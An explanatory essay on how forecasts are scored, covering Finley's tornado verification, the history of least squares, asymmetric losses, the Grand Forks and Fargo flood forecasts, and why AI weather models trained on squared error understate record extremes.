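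The built-in ratio also changes with the share of cases that have tornadoes, even though missing a tornado is just as harmful. In April there were 14 tornado cases and 920 quiet ones, so a miss counted about 66 times as much as a false alarm. In the 8-hour forecasts for May, there were 14 tornado cases and 544 quiet ones, so a miss counted about 39 times as much.

The number of extra false alarms that one extra hit offsets varies more under Gilbert's score, because it depends on how good the forecasts already are. At Finley's level, the number is about 4.3. It is 54 for a forecaster who does no better than chance and little more than one for a nearly perfect forecaster.

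These differences matter when someone uses the scores to choose between forecasters. Suppose Finley had issued 500 more warnings, catching 10 more tornadoes but adding 490 false alarms. Peirce's score would rise from 0.523 to 0.541, but Gilbert's would fall from 0.216 to 0.045. The extra warnings save money if a missed tornado costs a town more than 49 times as much as a false alarm, and waste it if the ratio is lower. Neither score measures that ratio. Peirce's score penalizes false alarms so little because, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* notes, it comes close to the hit rate alone when events are rare.

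Researchers still use Peirce's score. *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that rare events need an equitable score, which means roughly one that gives no advantage to any forecaster without knowledge. *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons* (2025) recommends it for extremes because it gives more weight to correct warnings of rare events. Its defenders can also appeal to Stephenson's distinction between skill, or how closely forecasts and events go together, and value, which depends on each user's costs. Peirce's score is a reasonable test of whether a forecaster knows anything, since a forecaster without knowledge gets zero, but it is a much weaker guide to which of two skilled forecasters a town should hire.

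### Peirce's other formula

Peirce's note also contained a formula that does include costs. If P is the profit from a correct warning and L is the loss from a false alarm, then:

average profit per prediction = (P × hits − L × false alarms) / number of predictions

With P = 49 and L = 1, Finley's 2,803 forecasts earn 1,372 − 72 = 1,300 units, or about 0.46 units each. Never warning earns nothing, and always warning loses 253 units. The 1,300 units also equal the difference between 2,499 and 1,199 in the cost table, because the profit from a correct warning is the cost of the miss it prevents.

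Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Others in the debate held similar views. Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary forecast, because what matters is "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance". A year later another meteorologist, Clayton, wanted to weight each kind of weather by its importance, "even though the weighting be somewhat arbitrary". Because everyone can see such weights, they are easier to correct than a weight that depends on how many tornadoes happened in April.

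The profit formula reappeared in medicine in 2006 as net benefit, which is the average profit divided by P. Only the ratio of L to P then matters, and a doctor can supply it by stating the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, used net benefit to compare programs that predict whether a breast cancer patient should lie face up or face down during radiotherapy to protect a coronary artery. They note that the profit and loss themselves are impossible to measure in most medical problems, so they calculated net benefit at many thresholds. They found that their combined models did well over a wide range.

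### The area under the ROC curve

Finley had to say yes or no, but most modern programs give a probability or some other score, and the user chooses the threshold for acting on it. The ROC curve plots the hit rate (vertical axis) against the false alarm rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. If the threshold is so high that the program never warns, both rates are zero and the point is in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, until the program always warns and the point reaches the top right corner. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of the cases and about 0.5 for random guesses.

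Finley's record is a single point on this chart because he gave no probabilities. The area under the straight lines from that point to the two corners is 0.761, the same as his balanced accuracy. So for yes-or-no forecasts, the area has the same built-in cost ratio of 54.

The area under a full curve reflects cost ratios that depend on the program, as Hand argued in 2009. Flores and colleagues give the calculation behind this objection for a program whose probabilities are calibrated. They use the probability the program gave to each case as a decision threshold and find the cost ratio for which that threshold is right. They then calculate the average cost of the program's decisions at that ratio, with the costs of a miss and a false alarm scaled to add up to 1, and average the results over all cases. A lower average means a larger area under the curve, so ranking programs by area is the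 same as ranking them by this average cost.

Two programs can get very different cost ratios for the same task. For a disease that affects about 2 percent of patients, one program might give every patient a probability between 1 and 3 percent, so its cost ratios all lie between about 32 and 99. Another might give 95 percent of patients a probability of 0.1 percent and the rest a probability of 40 percent, which puts most of its weight on a ratio of 999 and the rest on a ratio of 1.5. Comparing the programs this way is like comparing the running costs of two cars using a different fuel price for each. How bad it is to miss the disease depends on what the disease does to patients, and should not change when the hospital tries a different program.

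One reply is that the area makes sense if users choose how many cases to act on rather than a probability. Flores and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and others for a version of this reading. If each program's scores are replaced by ranks, from lowest to highest, the ranks are spread evenly for every program. The weights are then the same for every program, so Hand's objection no longer applies. This reading fits the allocation of intensive-care beds when a hospital doesn't yet know how many it will have, but not tornado warnings, because warning one district doesn't leave fewer warnings for others.

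Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which averages costs over the same spread of cost ratios for every program. The user chooses the spread. Lombardo and colleagues report that, for users who know nothing about the costs, he suggested a bell-like curve over the decision thresholds from 0 to 1, peaking at one half. This makes the comparison fair, but the assumed costs are still wrong for most disasters. More than half of the weight falls on thresholds between 30 and 70 percent, where neither error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the other. Only about 10 percent falls between 1 and 20 percent, the range that *GenCast* treats as typical of severe weather. A forecaster who knows even roughly how much worse a missed tornado is than a false alarm would do better to put all the weight in that range.

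## Squared-difference loss: what it rewards and why it became standard

Finley answered yes or no, but a forecaster of river levels, temperatures or prices has to give a number. The usual way to grade that number is squared-difference loss, (y − a)², where a is the forecast and y is the actual value.

The forecast with the smallest expected loss is the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. To see why, call the mean m and split the error into two parts:

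y − a = (y − m) + (m − a)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms: (y − m)², (m − a)² and 2(y − m)(m − a). The last one is zero on average, because the values above the mean exactly balance the values below it. This leaves:

expected loss = variance + (m − a)²

The variance is the average of (y − m)². It measures how much the outcome varies, and the forecast does not affect it. The other term is zero when the forecast equals the mean and grows as the forecast moves away from the mean in either direction.

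The main alternative is absolute difference, the size of the gap between forecast and outcome. Raising a forecast by an inch adds an inch to the error if the outcome is below the forecast and removes an inch if it is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above it than below, so the best forecast is the median, the value with half of the probability on each side. Data 100's textbook chapter *Minimizing Loss* uses more than 1,400 records of bus delays. The forecast with the smallest average absolute error for those records is the median delay, 0.74 minutes late.

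The levee town has a 95 percent chance of a 40-foot crest and a 5 percent chance of a 54-foot one, so the mean crest is 40.7 feet and the median is 40 feet.

| Forecast | Expected squared difference | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 feet | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| 40.7 feet | 9.31 | 1.33 |
| 50 feet | 95.8 | 9.7 |
| 54 feet | 186.2 | 13.3 |

The town should prepare for a crest of 54 feet, but forecasting 54 feet gives an expected squared difference 20 times as high as forecasting 40.7 feet.

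Squared-difference loss also penalizes a forecast that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If a forecaster predicts that a river will crest at 54 feet and it crests at 40, the squared difference is 196, the same as if the forecaster predicts 40 feet and the river crests at 54. But the town wastes 1 million dollars on sandbags in the first case and loses 50 million dollars in the second.

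The loss for a 10-foot error is 100 times the loss for a 1-foot error, so one spring with a 10-foot error outweighs 99 springs with 1-foot errors. The loss depends only on the size of the error, not on where it falls on the scale. A forecast of 30 feet has a loss of 100 if the river crests at 40 and everyone stays dry, while a forecast of 49 feet has a loss of only 4 if the river crests at 51 and floods the town.

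### From comets to a standard formula

Squared-difference loss became popular among astronomers. Someone calculating a comet's orbit had more observations than unknowns, and because every observation was slightly off, no orbit fitted them all. Astronomers needed a rule for choosing among imperfect fits. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Legendre, Adrien-Marie*, Boscovich proposed in 1760 to minimize the sum of the absolute errors, subject to a constraint, and Laplace proposed in 1786 to minimize the largest error.

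The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 in *On the Method of Least Squares*, an appendix to a book on comets. He admitted that "a degree of arbitrariness necessarily enters" when the errors cannot all be zero. He recommended minimizing the sum of their squares because he knew of no principle "more general, more exact, and more easy of application". The method gives one equation for each unknown, and astronomers already knew how to solve such equations. When several measurements of a single quantity disagree, the method gives their mean.

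Legendre also thought that the method kept extreme errors from having too much influence, which is only partly true. Squaring gives extreme observations more influence on the answer than absolute error does. If five measurements are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 64, the median is 12 but the mean is 22, which is far from all of them. In such cases, Legendre told readers to throw out observations whose errors were too large to be admissible.

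Legendre's argument did not involve probability. Carl Friedrich Gauss published a probabilistic one in a book in 1809. He also said there that he had used the principle since 1795. Legendre was offended and later accused Gauss of appropriating the method.

Gauss assumed that the mean of several equally good measurements is the most probable value of the quantity, or very close to it. He then worked out how errors must be distributed for this to be true. Sheynin (2014) reproduces the derivation in *C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*. To see how it works, suppose that one measurement is 3 units above the mean and three others are each 1 unit below it. If the mean is the most probable value, moving the estimate slightly up or down cannot make the measurements more probable. The gain in log probability from moving closer to the high measurement must therefore cancel the loss from moving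 away from the three low ones. So the logarithm of the probability must fall three times as fast at an error of 3 as at an error of 1.

Other numbers of measurements give the same result, so the pull must always be proportional to the error. The logarithm of the probability then falls with the square of the error, and the probability of an error x is proportional to:

exp(−h²x²)

This is the normal distribution, or bell curve, and h is larger for more precise measurements. To get the probability of a set of independent errors, Gauss multiplied their probabilities, which adds the squared errors in the exponent. The values that make the observations most probable are therefore those that minimize the sum of squared errors.

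Historians have called this argument circular, as Mathematical Reviews' *Gauss's first argument for least squares* notes. Gauss assumed that the mean was right to obtain the normal distribution, and the mean is what least squares gives for a single quantity. The derivation still shows what a person must believe about errors to think that the mean is always the most probable value. Gauss did not claim to have proved that real errors are normally distributed, and according to Sheynin, he later remarked that the derivation depended on a hypothetical distribution.

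### Laplace's absolute error and Gauss's second argument

In *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités* (third edition, 1820), Laplace looked for the way of combining observations that minimizes the average absolute difference between the estimate and the true value. With a large number of observations, the answer was again least squares.

The two losses agree here because the error of a combination of many observations is approximately normal. Normal distributions with a mean of zero differ only in their spread, so the one with the smaller average absolute error also has the smaller average squared error. Laplace also considered how to choose a value after seeing the observations. He concluded that it should be the median, the value with half of the probability on each side. But finding it required knowing how the errors were distributed, which nobody knew, so he used least squares instead.

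His argument has exceptions even for large samples. *The Method of Least Squares*, a list of the historical proofs, notes that it fails for the Cauchy distribution. Extreme errors are so common under that distribution that the mean of a thousand observations is no more reliable than a single one.

Gauss returned to the subject in the 1820s with an argument that started from the loss. He conceded that how much loss to assign to an error is partly up to us, and he chose the square of the error. *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* (Sheynin, 2014) reports that Gauss called the square the simplest choice and mentioned other advantages without explaining them.

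With that choice, he proved what statisticians now call the Gauss–Markov theorem. If the errors are independent, equally variable and average out to zero, least squares has the smallest variance among all estimates that are weighted sums of the observations and are right on average. The errors do not have to follow a normal distribution. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) explains that, unlike Laplace's argument, the theorem applies to small samples.

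The theorem gives anyone who already accepts squared difference as the loss a good reason to use least squares, because variance is an average squared difference, but it gives no reason to accept that loss. Some critics therefore accused Gauss of begging the question, although he had been open about making a choice. The theorem also covers only weighted sums with fixed weights. This excludes the median, which can have a much smaller variance than the mean when large errors are common.

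Gauss preferred his second argument. In 1839 he told the astronomer Friedrich Bessel that a measure of precision covering all possible errors was better than one based only on the most probable value. In effect, he had moved from zero-one loss, under which the most probable value is always best, to a loss that depends on the size of the error.

Most textbooks kept the first argument anyway. *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) describes this as unsurprising, since the second was very complicated and real errors were more or less normal. Sheynin adds that ordinary statisticians did not know the second argument until at least the middle of the twentieth century, and that even Fisher treated least squares as an application of maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observations most probable. Readers of those textbooks could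 easily have thought that squared error followed from how errors arise in nature, although Gauss had presented it as a decision about how bad errors are.

### What convenient algebra can justify

Convenience is still a major reason for using squared error. StatLect's *Loss function* attributes its popularity to the fact that it often gives solutions that can be written as a formula. Kuhn's *Why squared error?* points out that the variances of independent errors add. If a river gauge adds an error with a variance of 4 and the forecasting model adds an independent one with a variance of 9, the total variance is 13. Average absolute errors do not generally add this way.

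These are real advantages. An engineer deciding whether to replace the gauge or improve the model can see that the model contributes more than twice as much variance. But the town's losses do not depend on which formula is easiest to solve, and ease of solving matters less now that computers can minimize absolute error without much trouble.

Gauss further objected that minimizing absolute errors, a method he wrongly credited to Laplace, contradicted the principles of probability. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) quotes the letters in which he told the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers this. He also disliked that the method makes some of the equations fit exactly. In the simplest case, the median of an odd number of measurements is always one of the measurements, while the mean usually lies between them.

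This may seem a defect to an astronomer, who is estimating one fixed quantity from several measurements. Any of them may be imperfect, so a value between them is plausible. For the levee town it would be a small advantage, because the median forecast of 40 feet is at least a height the river can reach, while a value between the town's two possible outcomes describes neither.

### When the errors are normal

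Gauss's first argument supports squared error only if the errors are normal, because the same method leads to a different loss when the distribution is different. *Relationship between Error, Loss Function and Maximum Likelihood* shows that if errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the normal and makes large errors more likely, maximizing the probability of the data means minimizing the sum of absolute errors.

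Bessel showed in 1838, with concrete examples, that we cannot assume in advance that errors follow a normal distribution. He also found that the distribution is close to normal when an error has many causes and none dominates. This describes careful measurements fairly well, but an occasional blunder or faulty instrument can produce errors far larger than a normal distribution would lead us to expect. The astronomer Arthur Eddington preferred to describe the errors in a series of observations by their average absolute size, according to a passage from his 1914 book quoted in the blog post *a century ago*.

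In the levee town, this assumption could lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the forecaster correctly reports a mean of 40.7 feet and a variance of 9.31, and the council assumes a normal distribution. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3.05 feet, so the top of the levee is about three standard deviations above the mean. The council would put the probability of a flood at about 0.1 percent and decide against sandbags, which are worth buying above 2 percent. The true probability is 5 percent, so it should have bought them.

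The mean is not a sufficient forecast even when the distribution is normal. Suppose next spring's crest has a normal distribution with a mean of 46 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet. The best forecast under squared difference is 46 feet, 4 feet below the top of the levee. The chance of a crest above 50 feet is about 2.3 percent, so the town should still buy sandbags. The forecast of 46 feet is also the most probable value, but the distribution contains no information about what a flood costs.

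### When the errors are small

Squared error has another defense that does not depend on probability. Suppose that the true loss is a smooth function of the error x, and that it is zero when x is zero and positive otherwise. A smooth curve is level at its lowest point, so near that point its height depends mainly on how sharply it bends. For small errors:

loss ≈ ½ × c × x²

Here c is the curvature of the true loss at zero error. If c is positive, squared difference approximates the true loss up to a constant multiple, which doesn't affect the best forecast. So a user who doesn't know the exact loss might reasonably start with squared difference.

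This works for a thermostat that is never more than a degree off, if discomfort grows gradually in both directions, but it stops working as errors get larger. The next table uses the smooth loss exp(x) − x − 1, where x is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive x means the forecast was too low.

| Error x | True loss | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0048 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.005 |
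| −3 | 2.05 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16.09 | 4.5 |

At an error of 0.1, the approximation is within about 4 percent of the true loss, whether the forecast is too low or too high. At an error of 3, the true loss is almost eight times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high, but the approximation gives both the same loss.

The levee example also violates the smoothness assumption. Suppose the council buys sandbags only if the forecast is above 50 feet, and the river will crest at 54. Any forecast above 50 feet costs the town $1 million, and any forecast below it costs $50 million. The cost is flat near the correct forecast, so its curvature there is zero and the approximation implies that errors cost nothing extra. The extra $49 million comes entirely from the jump in cost at 50 feet, 4 feet below the correct forecast.

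Small errors can also be costly when the river comes close to the top of the levee. If the river is going to crest at 50.1 feet, a forecast of 49.9 feet is off by only 0.2 feet but costs the town $49 million more than a correct one.

Levees are not unusual in this respect. The encyclopedia entry *Loss function* reports that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming and the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb both argued that real losses are often lopsided and can jump suddenly. They wanted people to base loss functions on experience rather than mathematical convention.

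### Squaring punishes big errors, but in feet

Defenders of squared error can reply that it already accounts for disasters, since squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones. They are right about the errors themselves. In the levee town, if a forecaster predicts 40 feet and the river crests at 54, the squared loss is 196, while the absolute loss is 14.

However, moving from absolute to squared difference raises the best forecast only from 40 feet to 40.7. The 5 percent chance of a flood adds 0.05 × 14, or 0.7 feet, because the 14-foot rise counts in proportion to its probability. For the mean to reach the top of the levee, the probability of the 54-foot crest would have to be about 71 percent. If the probability stayed at 5 percent, the flood crest would have to be 240 feet.

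A harsher penalty for large errors would not solve the problem. If the council graded forecasts by the fourth power of the error, the best forecast would be about 43.8 feet. Higher powers would raise it further, but never above 47 feet, the midpoint between the two possible crests. A forecast of 48 feet is 8 feet from the likely crest and 6 feet from the unlikely one. A forecast of 46 feet reverses those distances, so it has the smaller expected loss under any formula that penalizes larger errors more and treats errors in both directions equally. To get a forecast above its 50-foot levee, the council would have to penalize forecasts more for being too low than for being too high.

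## Lopsided costs and extreme values in numerical forecasts

The simplest way to penalize low forecasts more than high ones is to multiply the error in feet by a fixed number, a, when the forecast is too low and by a smaller fixed number, b, when it is too high. If a is 49 and b is 1, a forecast 3 feet too low has a loss of 147, while one 3 feet too high has a loss of 3.

To find the best forecast, start with a low one and keep raising it. Each extra foot saves a if the river crests above the forecast and adds b if it crests below. Let F be the probability that the crest is no higher than the forecast. Raising the forecast is worthwhile as long as a × (1 − F) is greater than b × F, and the two are equal when:

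F = a / (a + b)

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that the crest stays at or below with probability a/(a + b). If a and b are equal, this is the median. If the ratio of a to b is 49 to 1, the probability is 98 percent. The crest in the levee town is 95 percent likely to stay at or below 40 feet, so the 98 percent quantile is higher, at 54 feet, which is above the levee. Forecasting 54 feet has an expected loss of 13.3, compared with about 33 for forecasting the mean of 40.7 feet.

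The town's real costs jump at 50 feet instead of rising with each foot, but the quantile still leads to the right decision. The 98 percent quantile is above 50 feet exactly when the chance of a crest above 50 feet is more than 2 percent, the town's decision threshold. In the earlier example of a normally distributed crest with a mean of 46 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet, the 98 percent quantile is 50.1 feet, just above the levee.

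Operations researchers know the rule from the newsvendor problem. A vendor buys newspapers for $1 each, sells them for $3 and throws away the leftovers. Each customer who finds the stand empty costs the vendor $2 in lost profit, and each unsold paper costs $1. The vendor should stock the 2/3 quantile of demand, which means running out on about one day in three. In 1978, the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett used the same loss to fit prediction formulas to data, a method now called quantile regression.

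### Forecasts that are biased on purpose

A forecast of 54 feet is too high in 95 springs out of 100. Averaging the forecaster's errors will show a large bias, but that bias makes the forecast useful to the town. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) works out how large such a bias should be and when it should change. It quotes an earlier textbook by Clive Granger and Paul Newbold, who readily accepted that outcomes are spread evenly around the mean, but wrote that "an assumption of symmetry for the cost function is much less acceptable".

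One of the two losses they study is the per-foot loss above. The other is LINEX, which the economist Hal Varian introduced in a 1974 paper on real estate assessment and Arnold Zellner later took up in statistics. If x is the actual value minus the forecast:

loss = exp(kx) − kx − 1

The loss exp(x) − x − 1, used above to test the quadratic approximation, is LINEX (short for "linear-exponential") with k equal to 1. When k is positive, the loss grows exponentially if the forecast is too low and almost linearly if it is too high. As k gets close to zero, the loss becomes nearly symmetric and behaves like squared difference.

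The best forecast has a simple formula if the outcome is normal with mean m and variance v. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero shows that the best forecast f makes the average of exp(k(y − f)) equal to 1, where y is the actual value. For a normal outcome, that average is exp(k(m − f) + k²v/2). It equals 1 when the exponent is zero, which gives:

f = m + (k × v)/2

The forecaster should add a safety margin to the mean, and the margin should grow with the variance. Granger showed in 1969 that the best forecast is the mean plus a constant when outcomes are normally distributed and equally hard to predict at all times. Christoffersen and Diebold extended this to cases where some periods are harder to predict than others.

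A constant margin can do harm in such cases. Suppose k is 1 and a river forecaster always adds 2 feet, which is the right margin when the variance is 4. The next table gives the expected loss in three kinds of spring.

| Variance of the crest | No margin | Always add 2 feet | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 0.5 (add 0.5 feet) |
| 4 | 6.39 | 2.00 | 2.0 (add 2 feet) |
| 9 | 89.0 | 13.2 | 4.5 (add 4.5 feet) |

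Adding 2 feet is worse than adding nothing in the most predictable spring. In the least predictable spring, it prevents most of the loss but is still far from the best choice. Under the per-foot loss at 49 to 1, the margin is about 2.05 standard deviations, so it also grows with the uncertainty, but more slowly.

These formulas require a good estimate of the uncertainty, and the forecast they produce fits only one set of costs. A bridge crew with different costs would need a different margin, but could not subtract the town's margin from a published forecast of 54 feet unless the forecaster had stated it.

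### Grand Forks in 1997

In spring 1997, Grand Forks, a city with very lopsided flood costs, received forecasts from the middle of the range. The National Weather Service issued two figures for the crest on February 27: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with a normal amount. A blizzard on April 5 and 6 then brought one to three inches of precipitation. The agency went on quoting 49 feet for another week while it assessed the storm. A log kept by the National Weather Service shows how late the higher numbers came:

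| Date | River level at the time | Outlook or forecast for the crest |
|---|---|---|
| April 13 | 42.8 feet | 49 feet |
| April 14 | 43.7 feet | 50 feet |
| April 17, midday | 49.6 feet | 50 to 50.5 feet |
| April 17, evening | 50.9 feet | 51.5 to 52 feet |
| April 18, morning | 52.0 feet | 53 feet |
| April 18, evening | 52.6 feet | 54 feet |

The river crested at 54.35 feet. According to FEMA, the levees protected the city up to 52 feet, counting 49 feet plus 3 feet of spare height, while press reports put the levees at about 51 feet. The Army Corps of Engineers reported that all the breaches and overflows seemed to have happened when the river was between 51.6 and 53 feet. About 90 percent of the city's 52,500 residents evacuated, and the flood damaged 83 percent of its homes. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* lists no deaths directly attributable to the flooding.

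The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, the river reached or passed the higher figure for 6 of the 12 outlooks for the town between 1980 and 1997. The statistician Nate Silver estimated from the agency's track record that the river had a 35 percent chance of topping the levees, which Chicago magazine gives as 51 feet high. If the errors were roughly normal around 49 feet, this implies a standard deviation of about 5 feet. The river would then have about a 28 percent chance of topping a 52-foot levee. The actual crest of 54.35 feet would be high but not very unusual, with about a 15 percent chance of a crest at least that high.

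A 28 percent chance of a $3.6 billion disaster meant an expected loss of about $1 billion. Governments later spent about $400 million on the city's levees and flood walls, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009). Even if such defenses lasted only one spring, they would be worth building whenever the chance of the disaster was above about 11 percent. There was no time to build them in the seven weeks between the outlook and the crest, and nobody knew beforehand how much damage the flood would do. But a 28 percent risk would have justified far more temporary protection and moving of belongings than a "49-foot crest" seemed to justify.

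At the levee town's cost ratio, the quantile rule would have given Grand Forks a forecast of about 60 feet. That forecast is a good reason to prepare, but the city shouldn't rely on it to decide how high to build. A city that cannot raise its levees by 8 feet in time may do better with the probability of a crest above each height, which would help it choose among sandbags, flood insurance and evacuation.

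### The forecast and its readers

The outlook had no figure for a wet spring. The agency could already simulate many possible springs to get a range of crests, but it was doing this for the Des Moines River and not yet for the Red. By 2009, its forecasters had a plot of 57 possible crests for the Red River, each calculated with the weather of a different past year.

The 1997 forecasts didn't state a range, so people guessed how to read them. The agency's survey team found that many users took the two outlook figures as a minimum and a maximum. Some took the later forecasts as a maximum, and others took them as certain. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes an analysis by policy researcher Roger Pielke, who found the same confusion in interviews that May. The Grand Forks Herald had written on April 8 that experts were "still forecasting a maximum 49-foot crest".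 Officials who allowed for error put it at anywhere from 1 to 6 feet. Pielke notes that nobody could say who was right, because the outlooks gave no figure for the uncertainty.

The number also encouraged complacency, because it was only 0.2 feet above the record from 1979, a flood the city had survived, and the agency repeated it for more than six weeks. The agency then raised its forecasts in small steps, so crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to move their resources to the places they could still save.

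The agency had included written warnings about uncertainty, so its readers share some of the blame. But the format seems more to blame, because nobody can properly allow for an error without knowing its likely size. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a review of the flood warning system, likewise found that forecasters conveyed the uncertainty poorly and that decision makers misunderstood it.

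Simulating more kinds of weather would have solved only part of the problem. The National Weather Service traced about 3.8 feet of error largely to the step that converts the river's flow into a height. The river's gentle slope accounted for 2 feet, bridges for 0.8 and a missed peak in the flow for 0.4, with 0.6 unexplained. Fifty simulated springs would all have gone through the same faulty conversion. An estimate based on past forecast errors, like Silver's, can include such faults even if no one has identified them, as long as they also affected earlier forecasts.

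Sixteen years later, forecasters made the opposite error upstream at Fargo. The 2013 outlook predicted a crest of 38 to 42 feet, with a 50 percent chance of topping 40, according to MPR News' *Why was the Fargo flood forecast off by so much?* (2013). Volunteers filled more than a million sandbags and contractors built miles of emergency levees. MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013) put the cost at over $2 million. The High Plains Reader reported that the river peaked at a little over 33 feet.

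Measured from 40 feet, the Fargo error was almost 7 feet, which gives a squared difference of nearly 49, while the Grand Forks error of 5.35 feet gives about 29. By squared difference, the forecast that led to $2 million of unneeded work was much worse than the one that preceded a $3.6 billion flood. The Fargo preparations may well have been sensible. If a crest above 40 feet had a 50 percent chance and the work would have prevented the damage, the work was worth $2 million as long as that damage would have exceeded $4 million.

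### Why squared difference blurs storms

A river forecast for one town is a single number, but a weather model predicts wind and temperature at hundreds of thousands of places. Predicting the mean at each place minimizes the expected squared-difference loss, but the mean of several possible storms may not look like a storm.

Suppose a storm will hit one of four towns, each equally likely. Winds will be 80 miles an hour in that town and 20 in the other three. The next table shows the total of the squared differences for the four towns, averaged over the four possible outcomes.

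| Forecast | Expected total squared difference |
|---|---|
| 80 mph in one town, 20 in the others | 5,400 |
| 20 mph in all four | 3,600 |
| 35 mph in all four | 2,700 |

The first forecast is the only one that looks like real weather, but it gets the worst score. If it names the wrong town, it is off by 60 miles an hour both where it predicted the storm and where the storm hit. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that leaves out the storm is off by that much only where the storm hit. The best score goes to a forecast of 35 miles an hour everywhere, even though no town will have that wind speed and the forecast would not lead anyone to close a school.

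Training an AI weather model to minimize squared difference also pushes its forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. The further ahead it predicts, the more places the storm could be, and the more the averaging flattens the forecast. The model may contain good information about the storm, but a user who reads its output as one possible future will expect weaker winds than are likely to hit somewhere.

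### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested how well AI models forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. They compared GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from Fudan University with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES calculates the weather from physical equations, while the three AI models learned from a reconstruction of past weather on a fine global grid.

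A record in this study is a value more extreme than any in the same grid square and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. One heat wave can break records in many neighboring squares and at several times, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

Over all the weather of 2020, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the biggest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar.

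The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also tended to understate heat and wind records, but much less.

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the models' difficulty in extrapolating beyond their training data. A physics equation still applies at a temperature nobody has measured, while a model that has learned only from examples may have no basis for a forecast there. They also mention that training on squared difference smooths out sharp peaks in the wind. If the training data are the main problem, a model needs examples of worse weather, perhaps from climate simulations, but if the loss is the main problem, changing it could give much better forecasts from the same data.

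In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. The AI models were predicting an average of possible futures, while HRES was predicting just one. HRES could therefore overshoot or miss an extreme, but it did not systematically shrink extremes toward the average. For the heat records of 2022, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the average of the European Centre's own set of forecasts more than 80 percent of the time. This gave it a much smaller error on the records than that average, even though both came from physics-based forecasts. Evaluating only the days when a heat record occurred favors the forecast that tends to be higher.

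### The forecaster's dilemma

This problem affects any grading based only on disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a part that is pure luck, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The first forecaster gives the known part. The second always gives zero, the overall mean. The third, called the extremist in the paper, always adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's number.

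| Forecaster | Average squared difference, all outcomes | Average squared difference, top 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the known part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Adds 2.5 every time | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is about ten times worse than the best forecaster overall, but is more accurate on the highest outcomes. Unusually high outcomes are usually due partly to luck, which neither forecaster can predict. When the outcome is 2.1, the known part is only 0.7 on average, so the best forecaster is too low by 1.4. The extremist's forecast averages 3.2, which is too high by only 1.1.

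In the levee town, a forecaster who predicts 54 feet every spring has no error in flood years, while one who predicts the mean of 40.7 feet is off by 13.3 feet in each of them. A council that reviews forecasts only after floods would keep the first forecaster and fire the second, regardless of what either knew about the river.

Lerch and colleagues list cases where the public judged forecasters in this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. Courts later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years. Forecasters who fear such a trial have a strong reason to exaggerate.

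Forecast evaluation can go wrong even when nobody cheats. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that evaluates its forecast after selling out of strawberries by midday. On the days with the highest demand, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low. Similarly, the newsvendor who stocks the right number of papers runs out on one day in three, and a manager who visits only on those days will conclude that the vendor always orders too few.

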